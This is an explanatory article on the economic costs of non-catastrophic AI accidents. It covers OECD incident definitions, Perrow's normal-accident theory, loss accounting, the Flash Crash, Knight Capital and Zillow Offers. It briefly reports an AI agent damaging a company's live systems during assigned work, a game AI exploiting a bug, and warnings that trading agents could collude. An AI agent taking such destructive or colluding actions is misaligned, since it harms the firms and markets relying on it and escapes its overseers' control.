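# Economic costs of AI accidents that fall short of catastrophe

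## What counts as an AI accident and how its cost is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems of limited ability already cause unintended losses. In 2026, for instance, an AI agent damaged the live computer systems of PocketOS, a software company, while doing assigned work. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or making purchases, as well as producing text. Estimating what such events cost, and whether those costs will grow as firms give more work to AI, requires some definitions.

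An AI accident is unintended harm caused by an AI system's failure or by the way people deployed the system. It is non-catastrophic if it imposes costs on firms, sectors or the public but falls well short of a national or global disaster. Most discussions also exclude accidents involving advanced systems, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

That last line was easy to draw in 2021, when *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) could describe artificial general intelligence, which is roughly the same idea, as "well out of reach". In 2026 informed people disagree about whether any present system comes close, partly because ability is uneven. A model may do a specialist's work on a problem whose answer a computer can check, then fail at an errand that an office junior would manage. The phrase "nearly all" also doesn't specify a test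 that a system could pass or fail. The line matters less for counting costs than one might expect, though. Williams and Yampolskiy held that AI could do harm only with the power people put directly in its control, and even a mediocre program has considerable power if it has the password to a company's database.

### Accidents, misuse and the OECD's categories

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes accidents from misuse, which is harm that somebody intended, and from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. The distinction between accident and misalignment is hard to apply when measuring the cost of damage. If an AI system deletes a database, nobody can tell from the loss alone whether the system "knew" better. Since no person intended the loss, it counts as an accident either way.

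Most recorded failures seem to be accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in 8. That count is generous, since it includes a video game's AI that exploited a bug to overpower its human players and a set of Wikipedia bots that undid each other's edits. The sample is small and old, and it includes only incidents that people chose to report.

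The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has drawn up categories that regulators in different countries can share. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm may be:

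1. injury to people's health;
2. disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
4. harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial loss counts as harm to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so near misses count as hazards. Perset and Aranda also state that incidents can arise from the interaction of two or more AI systems, including agents. Such harm is a multi-agent failure, and it can occur even if each system works as designed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies systems safety engineering to AI, makes the general point that many accidents happen while everything in a system works as intended.

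The OECD's term "incident" is broader than "accident" because it includes intentional misuse, such as voice-cloning fraud. At the upper end, Perset and Aranda define an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. This is a useful but imperfect upper limit for "non-catastrophic", since an accident that overwhelmed one town could count as a disaster yet fall far short of a national catastrophe. There is no monetary threshold, and each jurisdiction decides what is serious.

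The term "AI" also has no sharp boundary. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A trading program that follows fixed rules is a borderline case. Its failures are still instructive, because speed and close connection to other systems cause damage whether or not the program learned its rules from data.

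### The prediction of growing cost

In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) argued early on that the human, economic and political costs of such accidents will continue to grow. They argued that modern machine learning is powerful but fragile, and that firms, governments and armed forces will still build it into important systems because the benefits are large, the risks are uncertain and their competitors are in a hurry.

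They sort the failures into types and illustrate each with invented cases. In a failure of robustness, unusual input makes a system malfunction. For example, a power company's software shuts down several plants because an engineer elsewhere has mistakenly put simulated data into a public feed. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its owners wanted. A later version of the same software pursues high prices through a heat wave and wrecks the turbines because its algorithm doesn't account for wear. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Dispatchers watch a program send ambulances from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens but don't intervene, because its strange decisions have always turned out well before.

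Arnold and Toner expect severe accidents where competition is fierce, where many parts depend on each other in opaque ways, where the system acts too fast for people to intervene, and where users lack training or attention. They also highlight the risk of using one model in many places. If every car in a fleet relies on the same image-recognition algorithm, a flaw in it could make any of the cars crash. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many systems fail together because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw.

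The brief offers little evidence about costs. Its scenarios are fictional, though plausible, and it gives no costs for the real accidents it lists, which include crashes of self-driving cars and wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches. One of its best examples, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, uses no machine learning. Arnold and Toner acknowledge that later versions of the technology may fail less and that customers will demand safer products. They respond that old versions stay in use (airlines and stock exchanges still run on COBOL, a programming language from 1960) and that market pressure is unlikely to be enough by itself. These points give reason to doubt that the problem will fix itself, but they do not establish that the total cost will rise.

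### Normal accidents and their critics

A fragile component does not always bring down the system around it, and the best-known account of when it does is older than modern AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow began work on it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984) attributes these failures to a combination of two properties. The first is complexity, which means that parts interact in ways that no designer expected and no operator can understand at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that parts are linked so closely that a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

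A "normal" accident begins when a small part fails and the failure combines with another in a way nobody had planned for. The operators then misread what is happening. At Three Mile Island, Williams and Yampolskiy recall, two pressure gauges gave conflicting information. Operators of a loosely coupled system would have time to work out the problem, but in a tightly coupled one the fault spreads before they can. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds parts and therefore new interactions. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that the design makes them inevitable, however rare they are.

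Perrow's remedy is to build systems in modules, so that a failure in one does not cascade through the rest. His theory covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests, because Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system still fails. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster does not qualify, because the plant's owner chose to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. By the same standard, if a firm gives an AI agent unrestricted access to the only copy of its records and the records are lost, the loss is an avoidable accident rather than a normal one.

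The main objection to Perrow is that some complex organisations run for very long periods with hardly any accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied the management of a Californian power grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The carriers perform well even though many of the sailors are very young and nearly the whole crew changes about every forty months. Rochlin and colleagues credit constant training and an unusual distribution of authority. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck may halt flight operations without asking a superior, and is not punished if the decision proves wrong.

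Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both Perrow and his objectors in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow's chart of industries rates nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident and airliners rarely crash. The chart puts manufacturing in the quadrant that should be safest, even though it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, which have many accidents. Perrow had conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred some of the ratings from the accident records they were supposed to explain. His objectors chose systems that are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control, for example, is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

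Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. They also note that the reliable organisations, by their admirers' own account, all have staff who know almost everything technical about what they are doing. The people who run a large machine-learning model lack such knowledge, since even its developers cannot fully explain its inner workings, so the carriers' record offers little reassurance about AI.

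Much of Perrow's theory holds up, but not the claim that accidents are inevitable. Complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of accidents, and engineers can usually reduce both by giving up some efficiency. Whether a given use of AI has these properties is an empirical question, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly insists that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular deployment must describe the relevant interactions. Even an accident that is certain to happen eventually may not matter in practice if the system is likely to be retired first. An estimate of cost therefore needs both the rate of accidents and the loss from each.

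### Types of loss

Economic loss is the value of output, property and time that an accident destroys or uses up, whoever bears it. Direct damage is the most visible part and includes spoiled goods, broken machines and data that has to be recreated. Business interruption is the output a firm fails to produce while its systems are down. Response cost covers investigation, emergency repairs, lawyers and calls to customers. External cost is harm to people who did not choose to use the system, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car or a supplier whose invoices vanish.

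A transfer is money that one party loses and another gains, so it does not add to the total cost to society, however painful it is for the loser. Suppose, with invented figures, that an online shop's AI system offers 2,000 pairs of headphones at $10 instead of $110 and also corrupts the stock records. The shop closes for a day to fix the problems.

| Item | Loss to the shop | Loss to society |
|---|---:|---:|
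| Headphones sold $100 too cheaply (transfer) | $200,000 | $0 |
| Rebuilding the stock records (direct damage) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit lost during the closure (business interruption) | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Investigation and repairs (response cost) | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Time that customers and suppliers waste (external cost) | $0 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$255,000** | **$40,000** |

The buyers gain what the shop loses on the headphones, provided they value them at the full price. The loss from business interruption is also smaller for society than for the shop, because rival shops pick up $20,000 of the missing profit. A newspaper would report the shop's loss of a quarter of a million dollars, but the accident made society as a whole only $40,000 poorer.

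Fines and compensation are also transfers. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give economic losses and compensation separate entries on the OECD's proposed form. That is sensible, but adding the two may count one harm twice, when the victim suffers it and again when the firm pays for it. Adding insurance payments to economic losses has the same problem, because the insured loss is only the part of the economic loss that insurers pay. The form has 29 items, of which seven are compulsory, and the amount of harm is not one of the seven, so a report can be complete without any figure for cost. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* treats financial loss as quantifiable and damage to reputation as harder to quantify. Deaths and injuries also matter in ways that lost output does not capture.

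### Expected loss and the comparison with human error

Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. To turn that into a yearly sum, one multiplies by the number of occasions on which the event could happen:

*expected yearly loss = number of uses per year × chance of failure per use × average loss per failure*

If a firm runs an AI agent 200,000 times a year and one run in 50,000 goes wrong, it should expect four failures a year. At an average of $30,000 each, they cost the firm $120,000. If the failure rate then halves to one in 100,000 but the firm runs the agent a million times a year, it should expect ten failures and a loss of $300,000. The prediction that costs will grow can therefore hold even if AI becomes less fragile than it was in 2021, provided that use, and the importance of what people use it for, grow faster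 than reliability improves.

Each term is hard to measure. The OECD's monitor collects incidents from the news, and the OECD acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of all incidents. Calculating the chance of failure from a count of incidents also requires knowing the number of uses. Dulac and colleagues similarly say that safety comparisons in general should use accident rates for a particular activity over a common period.

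The average loss is even harder to estimate, because losses may be heavy-tailed, with a few very large events making up most of the total. Suppose that one failure in a thousand costs the firm $50 million and the rest cost $30,000 each. The true average is then about $80,000. At four failures a year, however, the firm has only about a 4 per cent chance of a large one in ten years, so its own records will very probably show an average of $30,000. This is one reason why researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, and elsewhere try to estimate the cost of AI incidents without relying on past losses alone. Common-cause failures, in which one flaw affects many firms, make estimation harder too. If a hundred firms each face a 1 per cent chance of failure a year, they can expect an average of one failure a year between them, whether or not they share a model. But if their failures all come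 from the same flaw, a century may contain ninety-nine years without a failure and one year in which all hundred firms have one.

Finally, a loss means little unless it is compared with what would have happened without AI. Suppose clerks used to do the work of the agent in the first example, and they made one mistake in every 10,000 cases, at $5,000 per mistake. Over 200,000 cases a year, they made twenty mistakes, which cost $100,000. The agent fails one-fifth as often, but its failures cost $20,000 a year more in total because each one is larger. If its failures were slightly smaller, the agent would save money compared with the clerks, but a measure that counted only AI accidents would still record a loss.

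A comparison of AI and human errors has to cover the same kinds of error. Leveson and colleagues complain that people rank the riskiness of systems without asking "likelihood of what?", and an error rate that lumps misspelt names together with emptied accounts has the same problem. The comparison also has to account for how people behave when they work with AI. The OECD's form lists human error and overreliance among the ways an AI system may be connected with an incident, and if a clerk stops checking because an agent is usually right, the resulting losses should count against the agent. Where AI does work that nobody did before, there is no human record to compare it with, so the whole loss is additional and has to be weighed against the value of the new work.

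## Automated trading: the 2010 Flash Crash and Knight Capital in 2012

The trading programs that failed in 2010 and 2012 were much simpler than today's AI, and most of them followed fixed rules. They are still worth studying closely because they caused the best-measured accidents among fast interacting machines. Exchanges record every trade, and regulators can obtain the records. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unwanted orders and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight's software malfunctioned, but the programs in the Flash Crash mostly worked as designed, which makes that crash a multi-agent failure.

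### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

Two American agencies investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staffs released a joint report on 30 September 2010, one of three documents in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report's account at length. That account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was then worth about $50,000, and the E-mini traded only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

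At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers were growing scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held against a fall in price. It used an automated program set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale would take.

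On an ordinary day, the rule would have kept the program's selling slow. In Kirilenko and colleagues' data, the market traded an average of 2.4 million contracts a day over the three days before 6 May, or just under 6,000 a minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and needed more than two hours to finish. On 6 May, it sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes to 2:45, roughly five times as fast.

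The first buyers included high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much for long, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the equivalent shares, or units in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and so spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the share market.

The high-frequency traders soon wanted to sell what they had bought, and often the buyer was another high-frequency trader. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, nearly half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This "hot potato" trading raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

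By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number waiting at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading for five seconds. It operates when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the E-mini's price by more than six index points. During the pause traders could still submit, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a new starting price, and when trading resumed at 2:45:33 the price steadied and began to recover.

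Some individual shares fell further than the E-mini. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, so falling prices triggered more selling. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 p.m. to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Firms that had to quote a price at all times used to post extreme prices as placeholders, which weren't meant to reflect a share's value, and that afternoon some sell orders were filled at those prices because there were no other bids. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

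### Disputes about the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, using data that identified the buying and selling accounts. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day but ended up holding little. They called the 16 busiest of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They then measured how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second, and tested whether this relationship changed during the crash.

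The High Frequency Traders' trading pattern did not change significantly while prices were falling, but the Market Makers' did. The High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts and the Market Makers never more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed an order to sell 75,000. In the minutes before the low, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and traders who could offset their purchases in other markets bought most of the difference.

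This finding does not fully clear high-frequency trading of blame, though it is sometimes read that way. A firm that always sells when its holdings reach a certain size will also do so in a collapsing market, where selling does more harm. Shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell significantly further as they sold. Kirilenko and colleagues make no causal claim from the relationship between holdings and prices, since each affects the other. Their data also leave out orders that never led to a trade, so they would not show a firm cancelling its offers to buy.

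Other researchers put more weight on the links between markets. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, argues that arbitrage broke down. Normally a large seller in one market reaches buyers in all of them, because arbitrageurs buy from the seller and resell elsewhere. If they stop, the seller reaches only local buyers. Menkveld notes that prices for the same share on different exchanges drifted abnormally far apart seconds before the plunge, and an article in INSEAD Knowledge adds that the shares in which this happened first were also the first to crash. Menkveld's paper with Bart Yueshen, *The Flash Crash*, describes the evidence as "suggestive", which seems right, because such gaps would appear if arbitrage had failed, but also if prices were moving too fast for anyone to keep up.

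The most public dispute concerns the role of Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London. In 2015 the US government charged him with fraud and manipulation, including "spoofing", which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. It alleged that his fake sell orders had contributed to the crash. If they were the main cause, the Flash Crash would be a case of misuse rather than an accident. Aldrich and colleagues tested the allegation against the complete record of E-mini orders, timed to the millisecond. They found the imbalance between buy and sell orders that the government described, but it came from orders far from the current price, and imbalances of that kind had almost no relationship with later price movements. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. They could not rule out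 that some trading programs monitored such distant orders and withdrew because of them.

Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the main S&P 500 fund began to reach the market late at about the time the crash started, which the joint report had not explained. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery followed immediately. The delays may have led traders to withdraw because they could no longer trust the prices they saw, or the frantic trading may merely have caused the delays by overloading the reporting. The finding was preliminary, but it suggests another possible explanation for the recovery, which is often credited to the CME's pause at nearly the same moment.

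Most of these accounts are compatible. The large sale is the best-supported trigger, and the accounts differ mainly on why a market that handled millions of contracts a day could not absorb it. Nobody can observe what would have happened that afternoon without the sale, and the trading programs' code remains private.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

At Knight there is little doubt about the cause. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a piece of code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

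The code belonged to a router, a program that takes a customer's order, splits it into smaller ones and sends those to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it from sending more orders once it had bought or sold the full amount. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anyone switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

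In July 2012 Knight prepared its router for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. That was safe only if every server had the new code. A technician installed it in stages from 27 July and missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

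The first warnings came on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending small orders for customers whose trades were already complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the trades were complete, but this information did not reach the router. Senior staff could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not linked to any control that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

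Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the bug while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion and unwanted short positions of about $3.15 billion. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

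Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the technicians who tried to repair Knight's system misread a fault while it was spreading. But Knight's accident was not a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense, because the firm had not tried very hard to prevent one. The SEC notes that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks used test data to quote real prices, and it had responded by fixing only that system.

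### Headline losses and lasting losses

Aldrich and colleagues say that hundreds of billions of dollars of market value vanished in the Flash Crash and quickly reappeared. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of shares in existence, so a few trades at an absurd price can change the value of millions of shares that nobody sold. An investor who held Accenture shares through that half-hour without trading lost nothing, and the crash did not close factories or spoil goods.

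People who traded at the wrong moment lost money, but most of it was transferred to other traders. If a stop-loss order sold 100 shares at $20 and the price returned to $40, the seller was $2,000 poorer and the buyer $2,000 richer. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from those at 2:40, which undid the most extreme transfers but left sales at half price in place.

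Even the fund company's loss was small compared with the headline figure. Aldrich and colleagues cite a fall of 5 to 6 per cent in the broad market during the crash. If the company had sold all $4.1 billion of its contracts at 6 per cent below the earlier price, it would have received about $250 million less, and the buyers would have gained that amount when prices recovered. The true loss must be lower, because the company sold many contracts while prices were still falling or recovering.

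The economic loss from the Flash Crash includes the months that regulators and firms spent on investigations and new safeguards. Some investors may also have avoided shares afterwards, which would make it slightly more expensive for companies to raise money. No reliable total exists for these costs, and any estimate of the effect on fundraising is close to guesswork.

Knight lost $460 million and did not get it back, but for society most of that loss was a transfer to the traders on the other side. Knight's buying pushed prices up and its selling pushed them down, so it traded on bad terms and they gained. In 37 of the shares, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. The SEC found that some other investors got worse prices than they would otherwise have had, while others got better ones. Those who got worse prices bore an external cost,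 but other investors' gains offset it in the total.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under a new rule on market access. This payment was another transfer. Society's loss was the work of unwinding the positions, investigating the failure and repairing the systems, together with any damage to Knight as a going concern. The firm ran short of capital and combined with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013. A merger is not in itself a loss to society, since the staff and equipment can keep working under another name. Knight's shareholders still lost money, and their loss is the relevant one for deciding how much a firm should spend on prevention.

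### Safeguards and how well they work

Two weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC told Congress that it was working with the exchanges on a rule to pause trading in any single share whose price had moved too far. Price bands replaced the first version of these pauses from 2013. The exchanges calculate a share's average price over the previous five minutes and reject trades too far above or below it. The permitted distance is 5 per cent for the most heavily traded shares during most of the day and wider for others. If the price stays at the edge of its band for fifteen seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. Separate circuit breakers stop the whole share market if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in one day, and again at 13 and 20 per cent.

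Trading pauses and price bands loosen tight coupling by giving people time to find out what is happening and buyers time to return. Under the bands, a share can no longer fall from $40 to one cent in three minutes. It is harder to show that these measures make the market as a whole more stable. Madhavan, in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012), linked the extreme price movements of 2010 to the spread of trading across many venues. He expected the reforms to help but did not rule out another crash from a different cause.

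That was a good forecast. On 24 August 2015, many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares themselves, fell far below the value of their holdings. doc.surf's *2010 flash crash*, an encyclopedia article, calls the new rules inadequate on that day. The pauses caused some of the harm, because traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held had stopped trading. Sudden crashes or spikes also hit US government bonds in October 2014 and the pound in October 2016. These show that the problem extends well beyond shares, though they are not evidence against the price bands, which do not cover those markets.

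Price bands would not have prevented Knight's losses, because they limit how far a price can move, not how much one firm can buy. Knight had its own control, which capped order prices at 9.5 per cent from the best price available when an order arrived. The control did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the problem, and it would have let through any number of mistaken orders within the limit. Knight needed a check on quantity before it sent each order.

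The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset financial limits, as well as orders that look mistaken or duplicated. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and its main obligations took effect in July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure. Brokers must also review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule. It had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

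The rule failed its first big test, though mainly because Knight did not comply with it. Its later record is hard to judge because the public hears about failures of pre-trade checks but not about the orders they block. Measuring the benefit would require brokers' records of blocked orders and an estimate of what each would have cost.

### Official views on AI in trading

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned that firms relying on a small number of similar AI models could take similar positions and all sell together under stress. Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, has also warned that autonomous trading agents could amplify price swings, threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, and collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 12 November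 2026).

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes academic research in which well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices are rising and sell because they are falling. Stop-loss orders had much the same effect as such investors in the 2010 Flash Crash, adding to sales after prices had already dropped.

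According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), a European Central Bank research paper of 18 November 2026 found that relying on a few AI providers could expose banks and asset managers to shared risks even when they use the technology for different tasks. A fault at one provider could produce a common-cause failure, disrupting one bank's fraud detection and another's portfolio management at the same time, even if the two banks never trade with each other.

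*Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) covers warnings from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, and from supervisors in the United States and Canada. These officials cited the dangers of high share valuations, borrowing by small investors and weak computer security, not trading programs. A fall in the price of AI companies' shares could be very expensive, but it would not be an AI accident.

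The Flash Crash only partly supports the warnings about what similar models could do. It confirms that automated selling can trigger more automated selling faster than people can respond. But the programs belonged to different firms and followed different strategies: one was selling a fixed quantity, others tried to keep their holdings near zero, and others traded on price differences between Chicago and New York. Requiring firms to use a variety of AI models would reduce the risk that they all make the same mistake, but it would not prevent a crash like the one in 2010.

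## Errors repeated across thousands of decisions: Zillow and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Prediction software can do damage comparable to what Knight Capital's router did in 45 minutes, but much more slowly, through errors that look unremarkable one at a time. In 2021 Zillow, a US property website, closed its home-buying business after paying too much for thousands of homes. The Dutch tax authority used a model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk in childcare benefit claims, and the wider scandal over those benefits brought down the government the same year. Neither system was tightly coupled, and people had months or years to intervene.

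### How Zillow priced its offers

Through Zillow Offers, which began in 2018, Zillow bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. To decide what to offer, it had to forecast what a home would sell for some months later and allow for repairs, selling costs and a margin. According to Zillow's annual report for 2021, gross profit in its Homes segment, which consisted almost entirely of Zillow Offers, was 5 per cent of revenue in 2020, before marketing, technology and interest costs. A forecast 5 per cent too high was enough to eliminate that profit.

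A company that buys homes using a pricing model that is right on average will still overpay overall, because owners choose which offers to accept. In a hypothetical example, a company makes offers on 300 homes, each worth $300,000. Its model values 100 of them correctly, 100 at $20,000 too little and 100 at $20,000 too much, so its average error is zero. Owners have a fair idea of what their homes are worth, so ten accept at $280,000, thirty at $300,000 and sixty at $320,000. The company buys 100 homes at an average price of $310,000, overpaying by $1 million in total.

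Economists call this adverse selection. A company can allow for it by lowering all its offers, but only if it knows how large the effect is. Testing the model on every home in a city won't measure the effect, because the relevant errors are those on homes whose owners accepted an offer.

A mistaken forecast for the whole market is worse because it affects every purchase in the same direction, so buying more homes does not average out the error. In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes. At that year's average selling price of $387,600, a forecast 5 per cent too high on all of them would cost about $188 million.

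### The expansion of 2021

Zillow stopped buying homes early in the pandemic and had resumed in all its markets by August 2020. It sold 5,337 homes in 2020 and 15,436 in 2021, but for part of 2021 it bought far more homes than it sold. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in one quarter and sold only 3,032.

US home prices rose by a record 19.9 per cent in the year to August 2021, and Fortune (2021) noted signs that growth was slowing. A model trained on such a year is likely to predict prices that are too high when growth slows, though Zillow's code is private and outsiders cannot confirm that this happened. Zillow also had too little capacity to renovate and resell homes, which pushed some sales into the next quarter and meant that its forecasts had to stay accurate for longer.

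On 18 October Zillow announced that it would sign no more contracts to buy homes that year, citing limited capacity. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), the company blamed a labour shortage, but it "quickly became clear" that Zillow had misread the market and overpaid. Zillow was soon offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

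### What the published losses count

News reports gave different losses for the same quarter. Michigan Public reported $304 million, the amount by which Zillow wrote down the value of homes in its accounts. The Inquirer reported more than $380 million, which matches the Homes segment's loss before interest, depreciation and share-based pay. With those expenses included, the segment lost $422 million.

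The two figures for the full year differ in the same way. The write-down of $407.9 million is the amount by which the homes' recorded cost, including repairs, exceeded what Zillow expected to receive for them after selling costs. It counts only homes worth less than they had cost, without subtracting the profit on others. The $881.5 million is the Homes segment's whole loss before tax. The accounts published by Zillow (2022) allow a breakdown:

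| Part of the Homes segment's 2021 loss | $ million |
|---|---:|
| Write-down of homes | 407.9 |
| Other operating losses | 242.1 |
| Share-based pay | 76.9 |
| Severance, cancelled contracts and other closure costs | 71.2 |
| Interest | 63.8 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 22.4 |
| Other income | −2.9 |
| **Total (components rounded)** | **881.5** |

In 2020, before the crisis, the segment's operating loss on the same measure was $242.0 million, almost identical to its 2021 loss excluding the write-down. Zillow Offers was losing money even when its forecasts held up, so the write-down and closure costs, about $479 million together, are a better starting point for the cost of the accident than $881.5 million.

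Zillow did not report in its filings how much of this went to sellers. When the company paid more than a home was worth, the seller gained the difference, and when it resold a home cheaply to clear stock, the buyer gained. Most of the $408 million was therefore probably a transfer. The exceptions are selling costs and repairs that cost more than they added to a home's price. Society also lost the use of homes that stood empty pending repair or sale, and the time that some 2,000 dismissed workers spent finding new jobs, but nobody has reliably estimated either loss.

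The error on each home was modest. The Real Deal (2022) put the average loss at about $25,000 per home sold, before interest, or roughly 6 per cent of the average selling price.

### A business bet or an accident?

Many people see Zillow Offers as a bet that failed. The company chose to own thousands of homes in a volatile market, and its shareholders knew that prices could fall. HousingWire's *How Zillow's model crushed its iBuying business* attributes the closure to growing losses and investors' lost patience. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports two reasons: prices were too hard to forecast more than six months ahead, and the business needed too much capital. Better software would have helped with the forecasting but not with the need for capital.

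Much of Zillow's $881.5 million loss came from risks it knowingly took, but the part that came from misjudging those risks was an AI accident. Its annual report attributes the write-down to "unintentionally purchasing homes at higher prices" than it later expected to sell them for. Managers decided how much to buy based on the model's forecasts, so the way Zillow used the model was at least as much to blame as the model itself.

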